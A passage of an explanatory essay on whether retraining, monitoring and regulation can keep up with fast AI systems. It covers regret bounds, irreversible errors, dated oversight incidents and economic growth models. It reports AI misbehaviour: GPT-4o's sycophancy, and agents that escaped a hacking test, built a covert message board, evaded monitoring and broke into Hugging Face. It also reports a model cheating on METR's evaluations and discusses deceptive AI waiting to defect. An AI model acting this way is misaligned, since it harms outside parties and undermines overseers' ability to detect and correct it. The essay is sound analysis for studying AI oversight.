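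Real delays vary. *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback* (Qiu, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound of roughly √(T + total delay) for that case. If every decision has the same delay k, this reduces to roughly √(kT).

Delay does much less harm if conditions stay the same. According to Shamir and Szlak's *Online Learning with Local Permutations and Delayed Feedback* (2017), the total loss is then of order √T + k, because old feedback is still accurate when it arrives.

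The table applies the three bounds, with all constants set to 1, to a system that people use for 1,000 days and can retrain in one day. At ten decisions a day, k is 10 and T is 10,000. At 100 a day, k is 100 and T is 100,000.

| Bound | Total loss, 10 a day | Total loss, 100 a day | Average loss, 10 a day | Average loss, 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's target, ρk√T | 1,000ρ | 31,600ρ | 0.100ρ | 0.316ρ |
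| Delayed feedback, ρ√(kT) | 316ρ | 3,160ρ | 0.032ρ | 0.032ρ |
| Delayed feedback in unchanging conditions, ρ(√T + k) | 110ρ | 416ρ | 0.011ρ | 0.004ρ |

Under the √(kT) bound, making decisions faster need not make them worse. The average loss depends only on the retraining time as a share of the whole period, because the number of decisions a day cancels out. For a system that takes 30 days to retrain and runs for a year, the average loss is √(30/365)ρ, or about 0.29ρ. Christiano's target would be no help here, because at 1,000 decisions a day it allows an average loss of 50ρ, although no decision can lose more than ρ.

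The total loss still rises tenfold under the √(kT) bound. The increase is harmless if the AI does the same work in smaller pieces that each matter a tenth as much. If it instead makes ten times as many decisions of the same importance, keeping the total at 316ρ would require cutting the latency to a single decision. At 100 decisions a day, people would have to retrain the system in about 14 minutes instead of a day.

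Whichever bound applies, the possible damage before a correction, ρk, also rises tenfold, from 10ρ to 100ρ. A company that could survive a loss of 50ρ would be safe at the slower speed but not at the faster one. A setting can therefore stop being low-stakes when the AI speeds up, even if no single decision becomes more important.

The bounds in the table also compare the AI with one fixed model, but in a changing world the best model changes. Wan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Non-stationary Online Convex Optimization with Arbitrary Delays*, prove a bound of order √(kT(P + 1)), where P is the total distance the best model moves. A P of 99 makes the bound ten times as large as it would be if the best model stayed fixed. If the best model moves a constant amount with each decision, P grows in proportion to T and the bound on the average loss stops falling, much as it does under steady drift.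 Christiano expects similar methods to handle a moving target, but thinks it would be somewhat harder to compare the AI instead with the most capable aligned model available at the end of training.

### Acts that nobody can undo

A low average loss does not make errors acceptable if a single error could be catastrophic. Suppose each decision has a 0.01 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 63 percent after 10,000 decisions and above 99.99 percent after 100,000. In the worked example, the faster system makes its 100,000 decisions in the same 1,000 days.

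Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that nearly all of learning theory assumes that no single mistake does too much harm. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, and they require the learner's total chance of causing one, rather than its average chance per decision, to approach that of a human mentor. Their general result is that, in the worst case, a learner either constantly asks the mentor for help or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would always have avoided it.

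A learner cannot safely find out what an irreversible action does by trying it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two untried actions brings high reward forever and the other brings low reward forever. The learner can only find out which is which by trying one, unless someone who knows can help.

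Asking for help works if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn and if what is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones. The learner asks when a situation is unlike any it has seen. Over time it asks less and less often, and its performance approaches the mentor's. But progress can be slow if situations differ in many ways. The 2025 bound on total loss after T decisions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. If the bound's constants are 1, the bound on average loss after a million decisions is 0.03 for one dimension and 0.53 for ten.

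The system also has to wait for a human mentor to answer before it acts. Rapid change would probably produce more unfamiliar situations and therefore more waiting.

### Whether correction would still work

Retraining must also remain possible. If an AI system disabled its own retraining, that would be dangerous even if it did no other immediate harm, because nobody could then correct the system's later errors. ρ doesn't measure this danger, since it is defined on the assumption that an aligned system makes every later decision. Disabling retraining instead violates the assumption that k is a fixed, finite number.

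Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, argues that continual training does little to reduce the risk from a system that has learned the wrong goal. A system that is still learning when it makes its thousandth decision is in the same position as one trained on 999 decisions and then released. If the thousandth decision is catastrophic, retraining afterwards comes too late. The main difference is that the continually trained system made its first 999 decisions in the real world instead of a protected test environment, which makes continual training more dangerous.

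Hubinger acknowledges that continual training might make it harder for a deceptive system, which behaves well while it waits for a chance to pursue its own goal, to turn against people. But he expects such a system to try at some point, even if it has to gamble, and does not think a later attempt is necessarily better, because an early attempt that people could recover from would at least warn them. None of this contradicts Christiano, who excludes catastrophes by assumption. But it means that a low-stakes setting is safe because of limits on what the AI can do, and retraining cannot replace those limits. Whether they would hold for much more capable systems is part of the dispute over capability thresholds.

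### Whether reviewers can judge

Christiano accepts that nobody can calculate U, because the best decision may depend on facts that people learn only years later. The argument for retraining assumed that reviewers could calculate it. The more modest aim is for the AI to do as well in expectation as an aligned system would, given what people know at the time.

Reviewers also see only the result of the decision that was made, and may not know what another decision would have led to. Arbital's *Online guarantees and AI control* notes that without this information, regret must in general grow in proportion to the number of decisions, so the average loss per decision never falls, however long the system learns. Trying alternatives at random can supply the missing information, but only where people can tolerate a bad result.

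Retraining thus relies on reviewers to judge situations that are new to the model, which can learn the right response only if someone recognises it. If AI-driven change takes reviewers beyond their experience, correcting the model quickly won't help, because they will train it on mistaken scores.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer might create a low-stakes setting. A slightly superhuman AI agent does research for an AI company in an offline datacentre. It works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, on a task that would take a person one or two weeks. AI systems then debate whether its actions and findings were right, a simulated human judge decides, and the company keeps retraining the agent on the results. Developers reset the datacentre after each task, which limits how many harmful actions the agent can combine.

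Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong case for safety this way, and expect good human judgement to be among the hardest parts to secure. They exclude questions that involve value judgements. They also warn that the debates might miss errors that are harmful only in combination.

Christiano similarly warns that AI could do enormous harm even if safeguards in government and infrastructure forced every large change to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. This could happen if people did not understand the pieces. For example, if each day's changes destroyed 0.1 percent of what people value and nobody noticed, 63 percent would be gone after 1,000 days. Slow change gives reviewers time, but they also have to be able to tell that things are getting worse.

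Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the proposal for a newsletter, makes the same point about safeguards that cannot understand what the AI is doing. Shah does not expect the low-stakes assumption to hold in practice, but values it because it lets researchers set distribution shift aside and study the objective alone. They would also find it harder to assume the problem away with this assumption than by assuming that the AI is trying to do the right thing, because the low-stakes assumption describes the environment rather than the AI.

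### Sorting decisions by reversibility

Because the assumption concerns the environment, people can check it for each kind of decision.

| Kind of decision | Examples | What a later correction can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Choosing a web advertisement; recommending a video | Improve the next choice, at the cost of a few lost clicks |
| Reversible for a limited time | Sending a bank transfer; setting the dose of a slow-acting drug | Undo the error if it arrives before the deadline |
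| Reversible singly but not in bulk | Recommending news that gradually changes a readership; making small errors in research that others build on | Fix each case, but not easily the combined effect |
| Irreversible | A vehicle manoeuvre that causes a crash; a serious surgical error | Prevent the next error only |

The retraining argument fits the reversible decisions well. Irreversible ones need approval or a safe limit in advance, however fast retraining is. Plaut and colleagues would also count discriminatory sentencing as irreversible, because overturning a sentence cannot give back the years spent in prison.

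Speed matters most for decisions that people can reverse only for a limited time. Suppose a bank can recall a mistaken transfer within 24 hours, and its reviewers need ten hours to check a day's transfers. If AI makes ten times as many transfers, the same reviewers need 100 hours for each day's work. Even working around the clock, they would miss the deadline for about three-quarters of the transfers, and any mistakes among those would become permanent.

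## How long human oversight takes, stage by stage

The retraining times in the examples so far, such as a day or a month, were assumptions. Records from 2025 and 2026 show how long two kinds of oversight cycle actually take. In the inner cycle, a company finds and fixes a fault in its own system, which usually takes days to months. In the outer cycle, legislators and regulators change the rules for companies, which usually takes months to years.

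### A faulty update withdrawn in five days

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT app. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates of the company's response.

| Date (2025) | Stage | What OpenAI did |
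|---|---|---|
| 24–25 April | Release | Sent the update to all users |
| 25–27 April | Detection and diagnosis | Watched early use and feedback, and concluded by Sunday that the model was misbehaving |
| 27 April, late at night | First correction | Changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm |
| 28–29 April | Decision and redeployment | Restored the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

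The cycle took about five days, and noticing and understanding the fault took three of them. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a short delay exposed many people to the fault.

OpenAI could have caught the problem before release. Some of its expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released the update based on those results and later called this the wrong decision.

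The repair was quick because OpenAI could restore a better version instead of retraining the model. GPT-4o had received five major updates in the year since its launch, or about one every ten weeks, so a retrained replacement on the normal schedule might have taken much longer. Restoring an old version works only if it still fits current conditions. In the spring of 2020, restoring an earlier traffic model would have brought back predictions of pre-pandemic commuter traffic.

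### An intrusion that took weeks to recognise

A 2026 incident lasted much longer. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. Agents running on these models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for ways to pass the test.

Reports differ on how long the intrusion lasted. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gives two and a half days. Hugging Face's own reconstruction, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), runs from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, about four and a half days. The shorter figure probably covers only the time agents spent inside Hugging Face's production systems, which OpenAI's technical report dates to 11–13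 July.

Reports also differ on how late OpenAI was, but they are compatible because they start counting at different points. The Decoder reports a delay of at least a week, while Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts from earlier signs. The table combines the dates in the technical report with those in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

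| Date (2026) | What happened | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared software store, which becomes an unauthorised message board | Fault begins |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the board and the forbidden internet access | First sign |
| 27 June | Responders trace an alert to agents in a hacking test; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | Detection and decision |
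| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the store offline, revokes the agents' credentials and resumes testing | Partial correction |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and rebuild the board | Fault returns |
| 9–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Harm to others |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who caused it | Outside detection |
| 19 July | An alert prompts a new investigation at OpenAI | Detection |
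| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion, informs Hugging Face and begins containment | Diagnosis and decision |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the family of research models and locks away their weights | Containment |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its findings, with its largest planned training run still on hold | Correction |

OpenAI took about a day after the alert of 19 July to diagnose the problem and start containing it. Most of the delay came before the alert, as the problem was first seen in late May, 55 days before the diagnosis on 20 July.

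People at OpenAI had many of the relevant facts during those weeks. By 27 June, responders knew that agents were using the store as a message board. But the leaders who dealt with the 5 July outage did not understand how important the messages were. Their repair took about two days. It fixed the outage but not the behaviour that had caused it, and agents were back on the internet a day after testing resumed.

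OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. They covered most internal use of its coding agents but not the hacking tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had already used its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitors.

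Outsiders could not easily have found the gap either. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, assessed GPT-5.6 Sol before its general release. In its 26 June report, METR called OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal use a reassuring sign. That same day, agents in one of the unmonitored tests gained administrator access to the software store.

OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions, an average of roughly 160 an hour. At that rate, agents would take about 80 more actions in those 30 minutes and nearly 4,000 during a one-day delay. Most of the recorded actions failed, so whether 80 more would matter depends on what they are.

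Hugging Face noticed the intrusion sooner, within about four days of the first break-in on Saturday 11 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates detection to earlier that week. The agents had spread through several of the company's systems over the weekend. After detection, staff used AI to analyse the attack in hours, work that they say would usually take days. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

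A fuller diagnosis took weeks. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an outside inquiry that began on 29 July and published its results on 26 August. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They returned the second time to clarify how OpenAI had compiled the data, and the third time because the data were incomplete.

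The investigators also had far more to read than three people could manage. The agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Looking at each one for ten seconds would take one person about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks. There were about 1,300 very long transcripts as well, and the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

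OpenAI did not put the research model back into use, so the cycle has no exact end. The closest equivalent is the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 45 days after the diagnosis and 114 days after the agents' first note. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes changes made after the incident, including monitoring that alerts people who can stop the model's work. By this measure, the cycle took nearly four months, although OpenAI had tightened its internal controls much sooner.

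The company kept releasing models during this period. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Agents running on it played a smaller part in the intrusion.

### How long outside evaluators have

Testing can find faults in a model before its release, but outside testers often have little time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the published figures. An AI model compiled them and miclchen checked only some, but most entries quote the developers or evaluators directly. The table adds one case from September 2026.

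| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of testing, starting 4 weeks before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |
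| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | None |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of the most serious risks. GPT-5 is the only case in the table that comes close. The cases in the table may not be typical, since many developers don't publish how long outside tests last.

Short access limits what evaluators can conclude. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long. Evaluators may also get no access. The UK institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before release (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was a first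 for a model from Anthropic, which makes Claude. The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release only a week earlier.

More time would not solve every problem. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete in half of its attempts. The model cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these reliable. It also argues that testing before release cannot show whether a model has learned to hide misconduct from its developer's monitors, because finding out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

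Testing after release also faces obstacles. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how several independent groups tried to evaluate Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The model refused some of their questions and passed others to a weaker model. Some groups withheld their private test questions because Anthropic would have kept a copy for 30 days. Anthropic then withdrew the model three days after releasing it.

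### Time between releases

A developer may release its next model before evaluators have finished testing the last one. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and Fable 5 on 9 June, with Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in between. These five models came out 31 days apart on average. Releases of its largest models then slowed, with Mythos 5.1 out by 10 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

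OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to Astra's safety documentation 19 days later. Google released models even faster. According to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Neon, released on 18 November, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, or about one every 16 days.

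A team that takes 20 business days, or four weeks, per evaluation could complete 13 a year, while a developer that kept up Google's autumn pace would release about 23 models. Two teams could evaluate them all, but each evaluation would still take four weeks, and the developer would release a newer model before it ended. This comparison counts every release as needing a full evaluation, but a smaller version of a known model may need much less work.

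Just reading the system cards in which developers publish their safety tests takes time. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was 319 pages long, which would take more than ten hours to read at two minutes a page. One regular reviewer of these cards admits in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* to skipping parts of it after recently going through similar documents for three other models. The cards also change after release. OpenAI clarified its account of Astra's alignment tests after six days and corrected some of its health results after 19 days, the same day it added the two newer models.

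### Law and regulation

Legislation takes much longer than any of this. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the act came into force in August 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months after the proposal, and legislators then had to add duties for general-purpose models. Those duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission's power to enforce them was not due to begin until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

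The act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, have an even later timetable. They were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards that companies would need were not ready. Under the proposal, the duties would apply by December 2027 at the latest for most of these systems, and by August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The December 2027 date is six years and eight months after the Commission first proposed the duties.

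In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that policymaking is too slow for AI. Congress can take several years to act, and Amodei expects AI to go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in that time. He considers even recent government measures at least a year behind. His forecast for AI is contestable, and he heads a company that sells AI. His claim about legislation has better support, since the AI Act took more than three years to come into force and general-purpose AI changed greatly while legislators were writing it.

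Amodei accepts that some delay is justified, because governments have grave powers they shouldn't use hastily and because acting early can mean acting on poor information. In 2023 and 2024, nobody knew exactly what form the most serious risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests, such as one that California passed in 2025. Legislators were still at the detection and diagnosis stage of the oversight cycle.

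Governments can act much faster with powers they already have. In June 2026 the US government completed a cycle of this kind in about three weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets out the dates:

- On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners.
- On 12 June, the government barred foreign nationals from using either model, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.
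- On 26 June, the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again.
- On 30 June, it lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

Government action began three days after release, and the public regained access 19 days later. In the meantime, Anthropic trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocked the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

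The government acted before the parties had agreed on what the problem was. Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same attack demonstration as Fable 5. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and outsiders can't easily check whether the order was justified. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the Commerce Department used export controls. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government has not published the order. An emergency power can stop a model within days without creating a general rule for later models.

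Voluntary agreements take an intermediate amount of time. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines fall three and four months after the signing, and the audits themselves will finish later than the deadline for hiring auditors.

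Regulators of other technologies may face a backlog if AI speeds up invention. Amodei says a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the US or European approval process, and he expects a surge of AI-designed drugs to overload it. Slow review would delay the change itself, because companies cannot sell a drug before regulators approve it. Developers of AI models mostly face no such requirement, so slow review does not delay a release.

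### Durations and lower limits

The table lists the durations from these cases. They come from a handful of well-documented events, so the ranges are examples rather than averages. Some stages overlap, as when OpenAI began containing the July incident while still investigating it.

| Stage | Typical duration in these cases | What sets the lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3 days for GPT-4o, including diagnosis; 11 days for the agents' return to the internet in July 2026 | Human attention, and how much of the system's activity the monitors cover |
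| Diagnosis | 1 day after a clear alert; 8 weeks from the first sign of the message board | Human attention, and whether findings reach the people in charge |
| Decision at a company | Hours to a day | Human attention, and who has authority to stop the system |
| Containment or return to an old version | 1 to 9 days | Computing time, and the need to keep the service stable |
| Correction or retraining | Under 3 weeks for a new classifier; about 6 weeks from the July diagnosis to GPT-6 Astra | Computing time for training, and human attention for checking the result |
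| Outside testing before release | 3 working days to 4 weeks | Human attention, and the access that developers allow |
| Redeployment | About 1 day | Computing time, and legal process if a government has suspended the model |
| Emergency government order | 3 days from release to suspension; 18 more to lift it | Legal process, using existing powers |
| Voluntary commitments | 3 to 4 months from signing to the first deadlines | Negotiation, and human attention for setting up audits |
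| New legislation | More than 3 years from proposal to law; 5 to 7 years to full application | Legal process, and the time needed to write technical standards |

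## How fast the economy could change

A law that takes three years to pass is more likely to come too late if the economy changes a lot in the meantime. World output grows by about 3 percent a year, so the economy is about 9 percent larger after three years. Some researchers think AI could bring explosive growth of about 30 percent a year, ten times the current rate, which would more than double the economy in the same period.

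### Ideas, output and people

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) attributes past increases in growth to a feedback loop. A new idea, such as a better plough, raised output. More output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. On the estimates Davidson uses, growth in world output first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400, and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took about 6,400 years and the second about 500.

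The loop broke in the late 19th century, when people in the richest countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose, so extra output no longer led to extra people. Output per person in those countries has since grown at a steady rate of about 2 percent a year, as new ideas have become harder to find but more researchers have been looking for them.

AI that could replace human labour, including in research, would restore the feedback loop between output and ideas. Output would pay for more computers to run more AI workers, who would find more ideas, which would raise output further. Population would no longer limit growth, because a company can run as many copies of a trained AI system as its hardware allows, whereas a human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and educate.

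The historical record alone is weak evidence that economic growth will become explosive. One curve that fits the data back to 10,000 BCE implies infinite output by 2047, which can't happen. Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain, and tentatively put its probability at 30 percent if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

### What separates steady from accelerating growth

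A simple equation captures the loop. If Y is output and a is a constant,

growth rate = a × Y^(c − 1)

When c is 1, the economy grows at the same rate however large it becomes. When c is below 1, growth slows as output rises, and when c is above 1, growth accelerates, though it may do so slowly. An economy that starts out growing at 3 percent a year would take 30/(c − 1) years to reach 30 percent, which is 30 years if c is 2 and 120 years if c is 1.25.

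Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, show what puts c above 1. In their model, output depends on technology and on capital, such as machines and buildings, and the economy invests in both. Two quantities matter:

- β (beta) measures the return to capital. Doubling the capital multiplies output by 2^β.
- λ/φ (lambda over phi) measures the return to research, allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Doubling research spending eventually multiplies the level of technology by about 2^(λ/φ), compared with what it would have been.

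Growth accelerates if

λ/φ + β > 1

Growth accelerates if λ/φ + β is greater than 1. Evidence from the US economy puts λ/φ at about 0.32, so β must exceed 0.68. As long as machines need people to work with them, β is roughly the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, about 0.4. The sum is then about 0.7, and growth does not accelerate. If AI can do all the work that people do, AI workers count as capital too, and doubling all capital would double output. β would then equal 1 and the sum would be 1.32, so the economy would switch from steady to accelerating growth even if research became no more productive.

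### Models with explosive growth

Growth could become explosive even without better technology. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy that invests only in ordinary capital and in more AI workers. If the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, the computing needed to replace one worker costs about $15,000 at 2023 chip prices. Output then grows by more than 30 percent a year if the economy invests at least a fifth of it, as Western countries have done in the past. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, the cost is $150,000, and the economy would have to invest everything it produces to grow that fast. Chip prices were halving about every two and a half years. If that continued, the cost would fall from $150,000 to $15,000 in a little over eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots.

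Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) summarises a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In its scenario of full automation within 20 years, growth rises to about 18 percent a year and wages fall by about 85 percent.

*GATE* (2025) describes a more detailed simulation, built by the research group Epoch AI. Investment in computing power and better algorithms allows AI to do more tasks. This automation raises output, and part of the extra output is reinvested in AI. An imaginary planner sets the level of investment to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. With the default settings, the simulated world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, according to the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*.

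That figure depends on investment far beyond anything planned. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* puts the model's ideal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, fifty times the $500 billion committed to OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* calls some of the model's predictions unrealistic, partly because it lets AI replace people in every task without robots or other equipment. The model also leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, and including it would make predicted growth faster.

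*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) is mainly about faster technological progress, but it also covers physical production. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect greatly accelerated research to yield skilled, cheap robots. These could mine materials, make parts, and build factories, power stations and more robots, so industry could expand without waiting for human workers. Based on how fast factories and robots can be built today, they estimate that industrial output could double every few years or even every few months. Growth would start more gradually, because people would have to help build the first robots. They considered the general-purpose robots of 2025 extremely clumsy.

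### Tasks that hold back the rest

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, expects much slower change because production requires many different tasks, and having plenty of one does not make up for a lack of another. A hospital with free and perfect diagnosis still needs someone to turn its patients in bed. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls such tasks weak links. It measures how easily tasks can replace each other with σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when they cannot do so at all. If σ is 1 or above, unlimited output of one task would make total output unlimited.

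Suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes. Total output is then multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of the US economy, so infinite software would raise output by about 2 percent if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti take all cognitive work to be a third of the economy. At their preferred σ of 0.3, an infinite supply of it would raise output by less than a fifth. The gain would be larger if the people who had done that work moved into other tasks.

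In their full model, automation also speeds up research, which leads to more automation. A parameter Φ (phi) plays much the same part as c did above. If it is below 1, growth eventually settles at a steady rate, and if it is above 1, growth explodes even with a constant population. Approximately,

Φ ≈ (yearly improvement in human work + automation rate/(1 − σ)) ÷ current growth rate

The automation rate is how fast the share of tasks that still need people shrinks each year. Jones and Tonetti simulate one case in which machines improve as they have across US business since 1950, and another in which all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry.

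| | Like past US business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Automation rate | 1.7% a year | 4% a year |
| Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth in income per person at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| Long run | 19% a year, approached very slowly | Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

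In the fast case of the May 2026 simulations in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), economic growth reaches 13 percent by 2040.

The slower case is close to the dividing line, so its result depends on uncertain measurements. If σ were 0.5 and the other figures stayed the same, Φ would be about 1.3 and growth would explode. Halving the automation rate would lower Φ to about 0.6. Jones and Tonetti estimated that rate by asking ChatGPT which tasks in each industry people had automated, and by what year, a step they call heroic.

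The two sides disagree most about how much a few remaining human tasks would matter. If machines became infinitely productive at 95 percent of tasks, Jones and Tonetti's formula would give 3.6 times today's output, while a similar formula from Erdil and Besiroglu would give 400 times. Erdil and Besiroglu set σ, which measures how easily one task replaces another, at 0.5 instead of 0.3, and this increases the gain from 3.6-fold to 20-fold. They also assume that all the workers and equipment from the automated tasks move into the remaining 5 percent, which multiplies the gain by another 20. That assumption is optimistic, because a redundant programmer cannot immediately become a nurse. Their evidence on σ is also indirect, since it comes from studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which Jones and Tonetti treat as a different quantity.

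Past automation may also be a poor guide to general-purpose AI. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that σ stops mattering for this question once the weak links no longer need people. It predicts robots as capable as a typical human worker by about 2030 and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so they would barely show a recent break in the trend. But the forecast depends on robots learning physical work as quickly as AI has learned cognitive work, and a single difficult task that everyone needs could still slow the rest.

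### Physical, legal and organisational delay

A fully automated economy would still need energy, land and equipment. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the sunlight reaching Earth could supply about a thousand times current energy use, and that cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 percent of habitable land. If efficiency never improved, land would allow output to grow somewhat less than a hundredfold. Even a hundredfold increase would take less than 18 years at 30 percent a year, so shortages of energy or land would be more likely to end explosive growth than to prevent it. Building equipment fast enough may be harder. China has sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and briefly reached about 15 percent, half the 30 percent rate of explosive growth.

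Governments could restrict AI, but Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that restrictions would hold down growth for decades when the gains from AI are so large. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but people smuggled out both. A delay too short to affect a forecast for 2100 could still matter for oversight. For example, a ten-year delay would allow time for five consecutive two-year legislative processes.

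Human supervision can itself slow growth. If AI remains unreliable, or people insist on making the important decisions, a large share of tasks will still need them. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case in which people keep a quarter of tasks and σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is a third. Their formula gives an eightfold rise in output, or about 23 percent a year if the rise takes a decade. If the economy grew explosively, people would probably no longer take part in most of its decisions, including many that they now review.

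Organisations also take time to adopt new technology. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between advancing AI methods, building useful products and getting those products adopted. In their view, adoption depends on how fast people, firms and institutions change their habits, so a model that passes a hard test may have little economic effect for years. Jones notes that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy.

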